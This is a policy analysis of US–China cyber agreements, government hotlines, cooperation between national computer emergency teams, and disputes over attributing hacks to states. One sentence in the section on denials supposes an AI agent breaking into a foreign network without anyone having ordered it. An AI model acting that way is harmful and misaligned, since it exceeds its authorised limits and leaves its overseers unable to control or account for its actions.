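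China soon extended its promise to other governments, reaching a similar agreement with Britain a month after the American one. In November 2015 the G20, which includes Russia and Brazil, accepted the norm against hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. By then the break-ins had been falling for over a year, so these promises cannot explain the early decline abroad, just as the American agreement cannot explain the early decline in the United States.

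The remaining possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect or moved to other targets. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye described one group that apparently stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 but went on to attack targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. The group still took over servers in the United States, presumably to use in operations elsewhere.

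Stealth is the hardest explanation to test, because a security firm cannot count intrusions it doesn't detect. There is some evidence against an organised move toward stealth. FireEye looked for a coordinated change in methods and found none. If Beijing did order its hackers to become stealthier, the order did not reach all of them. One group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools, and another replaced its tools only after a published report had exposed them.

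Of the four explanations, American pressure and Xi's reorganisation best account for when the fall began. Some hackers clearly moved to other targets. The agreement at most helped keep the numbers down for a while, and later American accusations suggest that this effect did not last.

### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

In June 2016 a senior Obama administration official would not yet say that China was complying, but Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that private security executives thought Beijing appeared to be keeping its pledge.

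The Trump administration reached the opposite conclusion. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative's office published an investigation of Chinese trade practices. According to Asia Times, the office found that China had violated the agreement by continuing to break into American firms for commercial information, as it had done for more than a decade. In November the office said that such theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March. FreightWaves' *USTR* reports that the office cited the security firm Carbon Black, which had found a sharp rise in attacks on manufacturers. The office is not a neutral source, since its March findings were the legal basis for American tariffs on Chinese goods.

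Joyce's account suggests that China behaved better for about two years and then slipped, whereas on the trade office's account the hacking had never really stopped. Joyce spoke on 8 November 2018 at a cyber summit run by the Aspen Institute, an American think tank. C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) quotes him as saying that China was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had eroded "over the past year".

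Criminal charges support what both officials said but don't settle the date. A Council on Foreign Relations report cites an indictment over intrusions at Trimble, an American satellite positioning company, that alleged theft for "commercial advantage and private financial gain". In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two more Chinese nationals with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security. These were prosecutors' allegations, which no court had tested.

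Observers offered different reasons for a return to theft. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that Beijing might never have meant to give it up and had only wanted to avoid getting caught. Experts quoted by C4ISRNET blamed the trade war, which gave China a financial incentive to hack American businesses. The trade war can't be the whole reason, because the erosion Joyce described began in late 2017, months before the first large tariffs on Chinese goods took effect in July 2018.

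By Beijing's account, China had never committed commercial theft, so the 2015 agreement required no change in its behavior. Chinese officials had called American hacking charges "irresponsible and unscientific" before the agreement, and they continued to deny any role in the attacks. In Seattle, three days before he appeared with Obama, Xi said his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form" or encourage others to do so. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not respond when C4ISRNET asked about Joyce's charge.

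Beijing did claim police cooperation as an achievement. The state-run *China Daily*'s report on the ministers' first meeting, *Consensus reached on cybercrime* (Chen, 2015), described hotlines, counter-terrorism and joint cases. A year later Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, said the dialogue had brought "tangible results" (CRI English, *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime*, 2016). The police talks seem to have been the main point for Chinese officials, whereas American officials had wanted a promise about theft and accepted the talks as a way of supporting it.

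### Building the hotline

For about a year the two governments kept to their timetable. They held the first dialogue in Washington on 1 December 2015, within the deadline. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), they agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer. China also proposed a seminar on terrorists' use of technology, and the United States proposed a meeting of experts on protecting networks.

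The Chinese delegation included the Ministry of State Security, which US officials suspected of taking over much of the hacking. The ministry was therefore helping to review how well China answered complaints about activity it was suspected of carrying out. Six other bodies sent people, from the justice ministry to the internet regulator. The list does not include the PLA, whose officers were the only Chinese officials the United States had indicted for theft by hacking. If an American request led to an army unit, the police minister would have had to raise it with an organisation that was outside the delegation and did not answer to him.

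At a tabletop exercise in April 2016, U.S. and Chinese officials worked through hypothetical incidents together to learn what each agency on the other side could do. Both governments called the exercise "informative and effective". By the second dialogue, in Beijing in June, they had agreed on the hotline's scope and procedures and planned to test it before September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). In August, the Ministry of Public Security reported that the hotline was running, about eleven months after the presidents had announced it.

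The table follows the three parts of the arrangement through the published summaries.

| Date | Requests for help | Tabletop exercise | Hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Timely answers promised | Not mentioned | Agreed in principle |
| December 2015 | Guidelines agreed, progress on earlier cases reviewed | Planned for spring 2016 | Scope and procedures still to be worked out |
| June 2016 | More exchange on cases and malware samples planned | First held in April, second planned | Work plan agreed, test due before September |
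| December 2016 | Joint status report on cases to continue | Second one not mentioned | Launched, both sides to "continue to use" it |
| October 2017 | Promises of 2015 restated | Not mentioned | Both sides to "make full use" of it |

### Did anyone use it?

The police forces almost certainly sent each other requests. Officials had identified cases to work on by September 2015, and by December 2016 they were keeping a "Status Report" on joint cybercrime cases. But neither government published how many requests it had sent, how many the other had answered or how long the answers took, although ministers had met to review this. The priority cases they named included online child pornography, e-mail fraud and illegal sales of guns and drugs, as well as hacking. In most of these crimes neither government suspects the other, so the cases test whether two police forces can cooperate but give little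 evidence of what happens when the suspect is a state.

The only public evidence that the hotline was used is a phrase in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), which says the two sides decided to "continue to use" the line and to review its use routinely. This implies that someone had used it by December 2016, but that may have been an official making the planned test call. By comparison, the OSCE's contact network has at least three published cases of use.

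Progress on sharing technical information also seems to have been slow. In June 2016 the two sides "decided to" share information about threats regularly, including malware samples. In December the wording was that they "propose to engage in" regular sharing of malicious addresses and malware samples, and they still had to develop standard procedures. Governments don't usually propose what they are already doing, so regular sharing had probably not begun. Some exchange may still have taken place, since the two sides planned at the third round to assess how useful the shared information had been.

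The talks may have been useful even if the hotline was never used. Segal, a sceptic, wrote in 2016 that the subject had become much less contentious. China-US Focus noted that American companies felt less need to accuse Chinese hackers publicly, which would have forced Washington to respond. The two governments had broken off their official cyber talks in 2014 but were meeting regularly again, and officials who might need each other in an emergency had met. Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce tension in this way. But it is hard to say whether the meetings calmed relations or were possible because break-ins had fallen and relations were calmer.

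### After 2016

The two governments began to scale back the dialogue before Obama left office. The 2015 agreement promised two meetings a year, but in December 2016 the ministers recommended one. In April 2017 Trump and Xi replaced the dialogue with a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which met in Washington that October. Cyber matters were one of its four topics, alongside drugs, fugitives and the return of illegal immigrants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017), both sides restated their 2015 promises and described the hotline as being for urgent issues in "significant cybersecurity incidents", which is closer to a crisis line than the original plan.

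The change of president did not end the agreement. Trump accepted it in full, which surprised a commentator for China-US Focus because he had broken with his predecessor on climate, trade and Iran. Officials hoped to make enough progress for another round of talks in 2018, but neither government appears to have published the results of one.

The existing platforms for US–China cyber talks did not include the PLA, a gap in the original design, and the American armed forces wanted to talk with it directly about cyber operations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, the Chinese side replied that it would be more fruitful to make "full use" of existing platforms, and was still angry about the indictment of the five officers.

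Speaking at a conference more than two years after the hotline was set up, Joyce accused China of breaking the agreement. American officials may have raised the matter privately first, but neither side has said that they used the hotline to do so.

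## How do national computer emergency teams share information across borders?

National computer emergency teams mostly share information by e-mail, usually about a handful of machines at a time. While the American and Chinese governments were still setting up their hotline, emergency teams in Asia and the Pacific were sharing hundreds of warnings a month on a platform where the Chinese team had an account. These exchanges can work between countries that distrust each other, largely because the teams don't address whether a government ordered the attack.

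States have no agreed definition of a national computer emergency team, as Dominioni and Hinkel (2025) point out in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. By August 2025, 96% of European states and 87% of Asian states had a national team, but only 43% of states in Oceania did. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all have one.

### A routine request

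Suppose a hospital in Osaka reports that someone is trying thousands of passwords on its staff login page. The hospital's logs show that the attempts come from thirty internet addresses, most of them on networks in China. The Japanese team, JPCERT/CC, takes the case.

To reach Chinese hosting firms, JPCERT/CC, Japan's national team, sends a single message to CNCERT/CC, its Chinese counterpart, which knows the firms and writes to them in Chinese. JPCERT/CC could use public registers to find the company that runs the network behind each IP address and write to every company itself, but a Chinese firm may well ignore a message from an organization in Tokyo it doesn't know.

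JPCERT/CC's message lists the addresses and the exact time and time zone of each attempt. A network company may give the same address to several customers in one day, and Tokyo is an hour ahead of Beijing, so a missing time zone could lead the company to the wrong customer. JPCERT/CC also includes a few lines from the logs, a case number and a request to find the machines and stop them. It encrypts the message and labels it to show who else may read it.

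CNCERT/CC passes the addresses to the companies. One company may find that an address leads to a small shop's machine, which somebody hijacked months ago. The company cleans the machine or disconnects it. CNCERT/CC then tells JPCERT/CC which addresses are offline, and may attach a copy of the password-guessing program so that JPCERT/CC can look for other victims. If the attacker moves to new servers, the two teams start again. The hospital can work normally in the meantime, although nobody has found out who was guessing the passwords.

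### A real case

Droz (2022), in *Global Incident Response*, describes an exchange of this kind. Serge Droz is a Swiss incident responder on the board of FIRST, the worldwide association of response teams. In August 2011 a man in Iran complained online that his browser was showing a warning about Gmail. The German national team happened to see the complaint. It found that somebody was impersonating Google with a false certificate (the digital file a website uses to prove its identity) from DigiNotar, a Dutch company.

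The German team handed the case to its Dutch counterpart. According to Droz, the two teams had a working relationship but no contract. The Dutch team contacted DigiNotar and Google, and Google alerted Microsoft and Mozilla. DigiNotar played the matter down, but investigators hired by the Dutch government found that hackers had broken in about two months earlier. By early September, Microsoft was removing DigiNotar from the list of issuers that its software trusted. At the Dutch government's request, Microsoft delayed the removal in the Netherlands for a week because government websites relied on DigiNotar.

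Nobody has established who did it. Most of the victims were in Iran, and Droz suspects the Iranian state of trying to read its citizens' mail. When he told this story at a UN meeting, Iranian diplomats objected. American diplomats were annoyed too, because he had blamed US sanctions for keeping Western responders from talking to anyone in Iran. The teams had dealt with the false certificates without settling who was responsible or whether the sanctions were to blame for the lack of contact.

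### Sharing labels

The label on JPCERT/CC's message comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard that FIRST maintains.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who receive it directly, for instance those in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
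| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

For the Osaka case, JPCERT/CC would probably choose amber, so that CNCERT/CC could pass the addresses to the network companies. The choice isn't always obvious to users, so FIRST published worked examples in autumn 2026.

The labels have no legal force, and a sender cannot check whether a recipient has passed the message to an intelligence service. The protocol therefore works best for information that would do little harm if it leaked. A list of hijacked servers is fairly safe to send to almost any team, but details of an unrepaired flaw in hospital software are not, whatever their label.

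### FIRST and the Asia-Pacific network

FIRST began in 1990 with a handful of teams. It now has more than 820 in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief, including companies such as Google and Airbus as well as national teams. FIRST helps its members find each other, maintains common standards and holds conferences, but it doesn't manage their incidents. Droz thinks the useful part of the conferences happens over dinner, and he calls this the "beer-to-beer network". About 700 people came to the 2026 conference in Denver.

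The Asia-Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT) is a regional network of teams, including those of China, Japan and South Korea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Challenges Facing Computer Security Incident Response Teams* describes it as a coalition of teams from thirteen "economies", a term that leaves open whether Taiwan is a state. According to slides by Zhao (2018), two Taiwanese teams were registered on APCERT's data-sharing platform alongside the Chinese one.

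Zhao's slides also contain some of the few published figures on how much teams share. Between November 2012 and September 2016, teams posted more than 22,000 items, including botnets (networks of hijacked computers), malicious web addresses and vulnerabilities. The monthly average rose from 228 at the start to 721 in 2016. Of the 28 registered teams, 23 had uploaded an encryption key and used the platform, so each active team shared an average of about one item a day in 2016. The slides do not break the total down by sender, so a few teams may have posted most of the items.

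### Why this works without political trust

A team that receives a request like the one about Osaka risks very little by acting on it. Its engineers can check whether the machine is guessing passwords, so the team doesn't have to take the sender's word. The sender gives an IP address without accusing any government, so an official who helps isn't admitting anything. The official is also usually helping someone in their own country, such as the local shop that owns the hijacked server.

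The teams also deal with each other repeatedly. If CNCERT/CC ignores a request from JPCERT/CC, it can expect slow answers when it later needs a server in Japan switched off. Droz advises new partners to start with simple cases, such as a fake bank website, and move on to harder ones as trust grows. A hotline for grave emergencies doesn't give the two sides this practice.

Differences in terminology still cause misunderstandings. African teams complained to Droz that Western companies never answer them. When he asked the large technology companies why, they said the questions made no sense. Droz found that the two sides used terms such as "phishing" to mean different things.

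From interviews and surveys with twelve national teams, including the Russian and Japanese ones, Dominioni and Hinkel conclude that lack of trust is a systemic problem, and more acute between countries than within them. States generally make agreements between two teams only where they already trust each other. Some teams share information only in return for something, or help only once an incident is spreading to their own networks. Personal contacts also disappear when staff change jobs. Routine sharing therefore needs technicians to have some trust in each other's competence and discretion, even if their governments have little trust in each other.

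Cooperation also weakens as requests get closer to identifying who was responsible. In *Building Confidence in the Cybersphere*, Hitchens and Gallagher (2018) found that states were particularly reluctant to share information on threats in advance and to help with investigations, including identifying perpetrators. For example, a team may agree to shut down a server but refuse to name the customer who rented it.

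### Exchanges between rivals

China's team has published more about its foreign contacts than most national teams have. In 2014 it had partnerships with 144 organisations in 63 countries or regions, according to slides by Zhu, a staff member. By late 2022 it had 274 partners in 81 countries or regions and had signed memoranda with 33 of them (China Daily, 2022). In the first half of that year it handled more than ten thousand cross-border incidents with others, according to the same article. China Daily's *CNCERT network security incident disposal cooperation* (2022) gives a total of over 100,000 incidents a year, so at that rate perhaps a fifth of the team's cases crossed a border.

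These are CNCERT/CC's own figures, and it probably counts a complaint as "handled" once somebody has processed it, whether or not the problem was fixed. In 2014 it reported handling 56,072 of 56,180 complaints, or 99.8%, and it is unlikely to have fixed nearly all of them. CNCERT/CC does not appear to have published how many requests it exchanged with the American or the Japanese team, or how many were answered.

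The Chinese, Japanese and South Korean teams have also held their own three-way meetings since the early 2010s, when Beijing and Tokyo were in a bitter dispute over islands in the East China Sea. The meetings are evidence that the teams stayed in contact during the dispute, but the number of incidents they resolved that way does not seem to be public.

There is even less record of sharing between the Chinese and American teams, and at the end of 2016 regular sharing was only a proposal. The United States and Russia had agreed in 2013 to link their teams, but the American and Chinese teams seem to have relied on ordinary e-mail and shared membership of FIRST.

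CNCERT/CC's public statistics about the United States are much easier to find than evidence that it cooperates with the American team. According to China Daily, CNCERT/CC counted 19,000 servers in the United States controlling infected computers in China in 2020, compared with 2,083 in the Netherlands and 1,923 in Germany. When similar figures came out for 2018, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai told China Daily that the US government had not dealt with the problem effectively. Criminals anywhere can rent a server in the United States, so the count doesn't show who was attacking China. But it does show how easily technical data can become a political complaint against the host country when it is published rather than e-mailed to another team as a request for help.

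### The UN norm

Under norm 13(k) of the UN expert group's 2015 report, states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency team or use their own team for malicious activity abroad. These two rules depend on each other, because a team that took part in attacks would be an obvious target, and foreign teams could not safely open its e-mails.

In 2021 the last expert group added that governments should avoid politicising the teams and should respect the independent character of their work. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, took part in the UN negotiations, and Droz credits it with much of the wording on emergency teams.

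The 2015 norm is voluntary, and no UN body can rule on whether a state has broken it. It also leaves a good deal out, including public accusations. In late 2024, according to CyberScoop, CNCERT/CC publicly blamed the United States for breaking into two Chinese technology organisations, though it named no American agency. It said the attackers had planted malware on more than 270 machines in one of the cases. The accusation was not an attack, so it did not breach the norm, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2021 advice. American engineers who get requests from CNCERT/CC may now wonder whether it will publish their replies.

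### Where a team sits

Most national teams operate under a government department, and which one affects who will talk to them. Britain put its national team with its intelligence services. Droz calls this a mistake, because the same service had hacked Belgacom, the Belgian telephone company, and foreign teams asked why they should talk to the British team. He also warns against confusing responders with the police, who want arrests and may prefer to leave a criminal's server running while they watch it.

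A national team's legal independence does not prove that it acts independently of its government. China Daily describes CNCERT/CC as non-governmental and non-profit, but it is also the main coordinator of China's response to cyberattacks, and it made the 2024 accusations. Chinese law raises a further doubt because the state expects to be told of vulnerabilities early. Droz recalls that Alibaba got into trouble with the Chinese government for reporting a serious flaw to the software's makers first.

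Dominioni and Hinkel recommend that governments define the team's neutral role in law or policy and separate it from their other functions. They still want a channel between the team and the foreign ministry. Without one, the team may not know when a routine request has become politically sensitive.

### The American team in 2025 and 2026

The US national team, formerly US-CERT, is part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the Department of Homeland Security. CISA lost many staff in 2025. Early that year, *The Guardian* cited anonymous sources who said that CISA had told its analysts not to report on Russian threats and that work on a Russia-related project had stopped. Digital Watch's *CISA reaffirms its commitment to monitor Russian cyber threats* reports that the agency denied any change.

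The United States has also withdrawn from some international cyber bodies. A commentary in Just Security argues that this hurts American security, because attackers often reach American targets through countries with weak defences, and stronger emergency teams in those countries could help stop them.

CISA still takes part in the responders' community. It was the local host of the Denver conference in June 2026, and its acting head of cybersecurity, Chris Butera, spoke there, according to FIRST. It is harder to know whether CISA answers foreign requests as quickly as before, since it does not seem to publish its response times. Fewer staff would probably slow its replies even if its policy had not changed.

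### The suspensions of 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, TF-CSIRT, an association of European response teams, suspended RU-CERT, a Russian team accredited since 2005. On 1 March CENTR, the association of European domain registries, suspended its Russian member. Its board condemned the invasion and said it had to safeguard trust among the members (CENTR, 2022).

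FIRST followed in late March. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022), the Russian security company received a letter saying its membership was temporarily suspended. Droz said soon afterwards that FIRST had to suspend all its Russian colleagues. CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet that portrays FIRST as a tool of the US government, names eight excluded Russian teams, including the central bank's, and says FIRST also excluded Belarusian teams.

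Droz blamed sanctions law, which he thinks is too vague for this work. The American and EU sanctions banned certain exchanges of technology with Russia. He said a cautious lawyer will tell a response team that malware is technology too, and that sending a sample abroad may require an export licence. A team that would have sent the sample within minutes now has to wait for legal advice, and many will decide not to send it. But sanctions are not the whole explanation, because the domain registries cited solidarity with Ukraine and trust, and might well have acted without any legal pressure.

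Despite the suspensions, teams can still write to each other directly where the law allows, and RU-CERT's entry in the European directory still includes its postal address and office hours. Nobody appears to have published how many requests went to Russia before and after 2022, so the practical damage is unknown.

### Can technical teams stay out of politics?

Droz compares incident responders to medical supplies, which governments usually exempt from sanctions. Russia is still connected to the internet, and its citizens are also victims of cybercrime. If a hijacked server in Novosibirsk attacks a German hospital, the German team needs someone in Russia who will switch it off, even if the two governments are on bad terms. Droz also argues that Kaspersky is the only serious antivirus company that investigates American state hackers, so shutting it out leaves everyone else knowing less. The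 Council on Foreign Relations adds that contact between teams can serve as a diplomatic channel when relations between their governments are strained.

The opposing argument is that governments will interfere with their own teams. *When the Chips Were Down, Russian Cybersecurity Picked a Side* (Uren, 2025) discusses a study by the American think tank CNA of three Russian security companies, including Kaspersky. All three had ties to the Russian state before the invasion of Ukraine, and those ties have since become stronger. Even an honest engineer at such a company may be unable to refuse an intelligence service that asks what foreign teams have sent him.

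During the war, the response team of Ukraine's defence ministry joined FIRST, and the ministry listed prompt information on new threats among the benefits. But Ukrainian responders could hardly share what they know about Russian malware on a mailing list that Russian teams also read.

Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of information. Droz's argument is strongest for requests to shut down a server, where Russian help harms nobody. His critics are right about early warnings and vulnerability details, which an intelligence service could exploit. Suspending a team's whole membership cuts off both kinds of exchange. FIRST might have shut Russian teams out of its confidential exchanges but kept an agreed address for shutdown requests, if the lawyers had allowed it. Suspensions are also hard to reverse while the war continues. In August 2026, four and a half years after the invasion,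 TF-CSIRT still listed RU-CERT as suspended.

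## How did disputes over attribution limit the channels?

In May 2014 China suspended a joint cyber working group with the United States because Washington had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. The two governments later resumed talks, but they still disagree about how much evidence an accuser should provide, and each dismisses the other's charges. Governments can use a channel to exchange an accusation and a denial within minutes, but the exchange rarely gives either side a reason to believe the other.

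### From a technical trace to a named government

Investigators first compare what the intruder left behind, such as malware, server addresses and the times commands were typed, with evidence from earlier break-ins. If enough details match, they treat the incidents as the work of one group and name it. Microsoft, for example, uses "Typhoon" in the names of groups it links to China, such as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. At this stage the name stands for a pattern of similar break-ins, and a false flag or a hijacked server can still mislead investigators.

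Investigators must next connect the group to people. The Indian Express' *How China-linked hackers targeted NASA, Senate and US critical networks* describes a case from August 2026. In an affidavit, an FBI agent alleged that hackers had worked since 2018 through a technology company in Nanjing, reaching or targeting the US Senate, the Federal Reserve, hospitals and power companies. Damon Rouse, an engineer at the American network company Lumen who had studied for months how suspected Chinese hackers route their traffic, pointed out that a firm with paying customers leaves a paper trail. CNN found that the company had advertised for engineers who could work on "large-scale penetration projects".

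Connecting the people to a government is harder. The FBI alleged that the firm's customers included the Ministry of State Security and the army, but a sale alone doesn't show who ordered a particular break-in. The United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) collects the legal views of 15 governments. The American entry gives the usual test, under which a state is responsible for its own agencies and for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or whose work it later adopts as its own. China would therefore be responsible if a ministry officer used the Nanjing firm's platform to enter the Senate's network, but probably not if the firm's staff broke in on their own account and offered the files for sale afterwards.

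Australia's contribution to the same collection separates the factual and legal findings on attribution from the political decision to disclose them, publicly or privately, so a government may be sure of both findings and still say nothing.

### Why accusers hold back their evidence

Server logs may show that a command came from an address in Nanjing. To show who gave the order, an agency may need an intercepted message or an informant. Once it publishes the message, the other side can work out which telephone or mailbox was compromised and stop using it. The accuser then loses the source and may get no warning of the next attack.

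A private channel can spare the accused government embarrassment, but it doesn't make the evidence safer to share. A hotline delivers the evidence directly to that government, which is the party that must not learn the source.

Governments partly avoid this problem by publishing what police or security companies found and withholding the intelligence. Segal (2022) told a US congressional commission that as the US government named Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers, it argued that attribution was less difficult than people once believed. That may well be true for the NSA, but a diplomat from Brazil or Kenya has no way to check the accusations. *The 2015 GGE Report* (Grigsby, 2015) described the American practice until then as a "trust us" approach.

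### "Should be substantiated"

In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that a sign that an activity came from a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state. They also agreed that accusations that a state organised wrongful acts "should be substantiated".

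The experts put these sentences in a list of views on international law, not among their eleven norms, and merely "noted" the point about accusations. They also left out nearly everything an official would need to apply it: who must see the evidence, how much is enough, and whether the rule covers private complaints as well as press conferences. Grigsby reports that Russia had the text inserted at the last minute. This puzzled him because China usually complained loudest about missing proof, and his article at first credited China by mistake.

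In the 2021 collection, Russia asked for the sentence to become legally binding and wanted states to refrain from public blame without "necessary technical evidence". The United States read it in almost the opposite way, holding that a state "acts as its own judge of the facts", must be reasonable but need not be certain, and has no legal duty to reveal its evidence. It added, however, that public accusations should, wherever feasible, include enough information for others to cross-check them. Australia claimed the right to attribute at its "sole discretion".

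In *Remarks by Mr. Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation*, Wang (2025) proposed an "authoritative and impartial" mechanism for attribution under the UN. Before the UN working group's final session in July 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs also asked for evidence for attribution to be a priority in future talks. An international body could make accusations more credible to third countries. But American and Chinese agencies would have to give it the sources they are protecting, and an accused state would have to let it examine servers. It seems unlikely that either government would agree to both.

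The disagreement over attribution is narrower than the speeches suggest. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a joint European–Chinese report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, both sides accepted that states must substantiate allegations. They differed over how strict the requirement should be, especially when a victim wants to take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that a victim may use to make the other state stop. A loose standard of proof therefore also makes it easier to retaliate. Hitchens and Gallagher list countermeasures and self-defence among the disputes that caused the 2017 UN expert group to fail.

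The dispute over evidence also became part of a larger one over whether cyber operations need new law. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026) describes how states in the UN talks of 2021 to 2025 divided between those that thought existing law sufficient, such as Australia and Japan, and those that wanted new binding rules, such as Russia and China. A few, including Brazil, thought the two positions were compatible. Each position suits the states that hold it. States with strong intelligence services benefit from a rule that lets them judge the evidence for themselves, while states that are often accused benefit from a high standard of proof. China's interest has become more mixed, because it now regularly accuses the United States and would have to meet its own standard.

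### What is a denial worth?

Suppose officials in State A think there is a 50% chance that State B ordered an intrusion. They call B, and B denies it. Suppose also that a guilty government would deny it 95% of the time and an innocent one always would.

In 200 cases like this, B is guilty in 100 and denies it in 95 of those. In the other 100, B is innocent and always denies involvement. A therefore hears 195 denials, of which 95 are false, so the chance that B is guilty after a denial is 95 out of 195, or about 49%. A's estimate before the call was 50%, so the denial barely changes it.

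Now suppose B sends the logs of the server involved. An innocent state can supply them 80% of the time, since logs are sometimes deleted or too sensitive to share, and a guilty state can fake them convincingly 10% of the time. A then receives 80 genuine sets and 10 fakes, so the chance that B is guilty falls to 10 out of 90, or about 11%.

In general, the new estimate equals pg / (pg + (1 − p)i), where p is the starting probability of guilt, g is how often a guilty state gives that reply, and i is how often an innocent one does. A reply is informative only if g and i are far apart. The table applies this formula to officials who start out undecided and those who are already fairly sure.

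| B's reply | A starts at 50% | A starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Denial only | 49% | Just under 90% |
| Logs supplied | 11% | 53% |
| Logs requested but not supplied | 82% | 98% |

All the percentages are invented, and the results depend on them. An innocent state might share its logs only 20% of the time because it doesn't want a rival to see how its networks are built. In that case, sharing them lowers the estimated probability of guilt from 50% to only 33%, and refusing raises it to just 53%, because innocent states would usually refuse too.

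Guilty governments may deny involvement even more than 95% of the time. An analysis published by DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, lists "consistent denial of involvement" as the first feature of China's response to Western accusations. If a guilty government always denies involvement, its denial is no evidence of innocence. A private channel could help if governments were franker there than in public. If a guilty state denied involvement only 70% of the time in confidential talks, a denial would lower the estimated probability of guilt from 50% to about 41%. This modest gain would last only while the accused trusted the other side not to publish an admission.

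The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network. A careless country and a hostile one would both reply that nobody ordered it, and only the developer's records of the agent's instructions could help to tell them apart.

### Did anyone try a private channel first?

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of five People's Liberation Army officers on charges of breaking into American nuclear, metals and solar companies. Within a day Beijing called the charges fabricated and suspended the US–China cyber working group.

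American officials had tried private talks about the general problem. Obama raised commercial hacking with Xi when they met in California in June 2013, and the working group held its first meeting the following month. Neither government seems to have published a record showing whether the Americans brought up these five officers before charging them.

The indictment gave names and dates of individual break-ins, so it was much closer to "substantiated" than an anonymous briefing to a newspaper. China had asked for evidence, but it closed the channel after the indictment provided some. The detail probably caused more offence, because naming serving officers humiliated them. Sixteen months passed before the two presidents announced a new arrangement. But Chinese break-ins began to fall within weeks or months of the indictment, so the accusation may have achieved more than the working group had.

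**Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.** In 2023 American officials accused China of entering power, water and military transport networks in a campaign called Volt Typhoon, possibly to sabotage a US response to an invasion of Taiwan. The Indian Express reports that officials saw no legitimate reason for these intrusions. They were inferring the motive from the target, since there is little to spy on in a water plant. In 2024 they also accused China of the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone networks, whose targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance.

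The two governments discussed infrastructure attacks directly. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Washington had sent China a clear message about the consequences of destructive attacks. In an interview carried by Geopolitechs, China's cyber coordinator, Wang Lei, replied that Beijing had told the Biden administration it rejected "baseless accusations" and had raised complaints of its own. Both governments therefore used a private channel, apparently to repeat their public positions. Only fragments of what else they said have become public. These exchanges cannot be shown to have preceded the accusations of 2023, and no public account appears to describe an approach to Beijing before the Salt Typhoon case became known.

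China then contested the attribution itself. Wang told the UN in March 2025 that Chinese security institutions had shown Volt Typhoon to be an international ransomware gang, and that other countries were framing China. For this claim to be credible, there must be a reason why a gang that depends on ransom would remain in a water company's network without demanding payment. When the American delegation accused China at the same session, Wang replied that it had done so "without any evidence", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Lei Exercised Right to Reply in Response to US Remarks* (2025).

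On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which they said a state-sponsored group called QTFY had created. The next day Beijing warned Washington against "smearing" China, according to CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026). Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian as saying that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong".

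The evidence included an FBI affidavit and Lumen's published technical findings. That evidence is open to doubt, but China responded within a day, with the same answer it gives when there is no affidavit. A private warning to Beijing about what the FBI was going to seize would also have defeated the purpose, because the operators could have moved everything elsewhere.

**China's accusations against the NSA.** In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Lin raised the case again in August 2026, saying that the NSA had placed tools there for possible sabotage and that the American side had "never made a response". He did not make clear whether China had asked Washington privately or only expected an answer to its public charge. In this case, as in the Chinese emergency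 team's accusations of 2024, Chinese agencies published charges that rest largely on evidence only the accuser can check, a practice Beijing has long criticised. China can also learn very little from American silence, for the same reason that it could learn little from a denial.

There is no public proof that the accuser in any of these cases first raised the specific charge with the other government, though some probably did so in secret. But public accusations also serve purposes that a hotline cannot. Grigsby describes Washington as willing to "name and shame" to deter attacks. Many accusations also include advice for possible victims, who would not see a warning sent only to the other government. In October 2026, about two weeks after Trump and Xi had agreed to set up their AI channel, the NSA (2026) joined the FBI in an advisory on "Chinese Government-linked" hackers who were seeking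 sensitive data.

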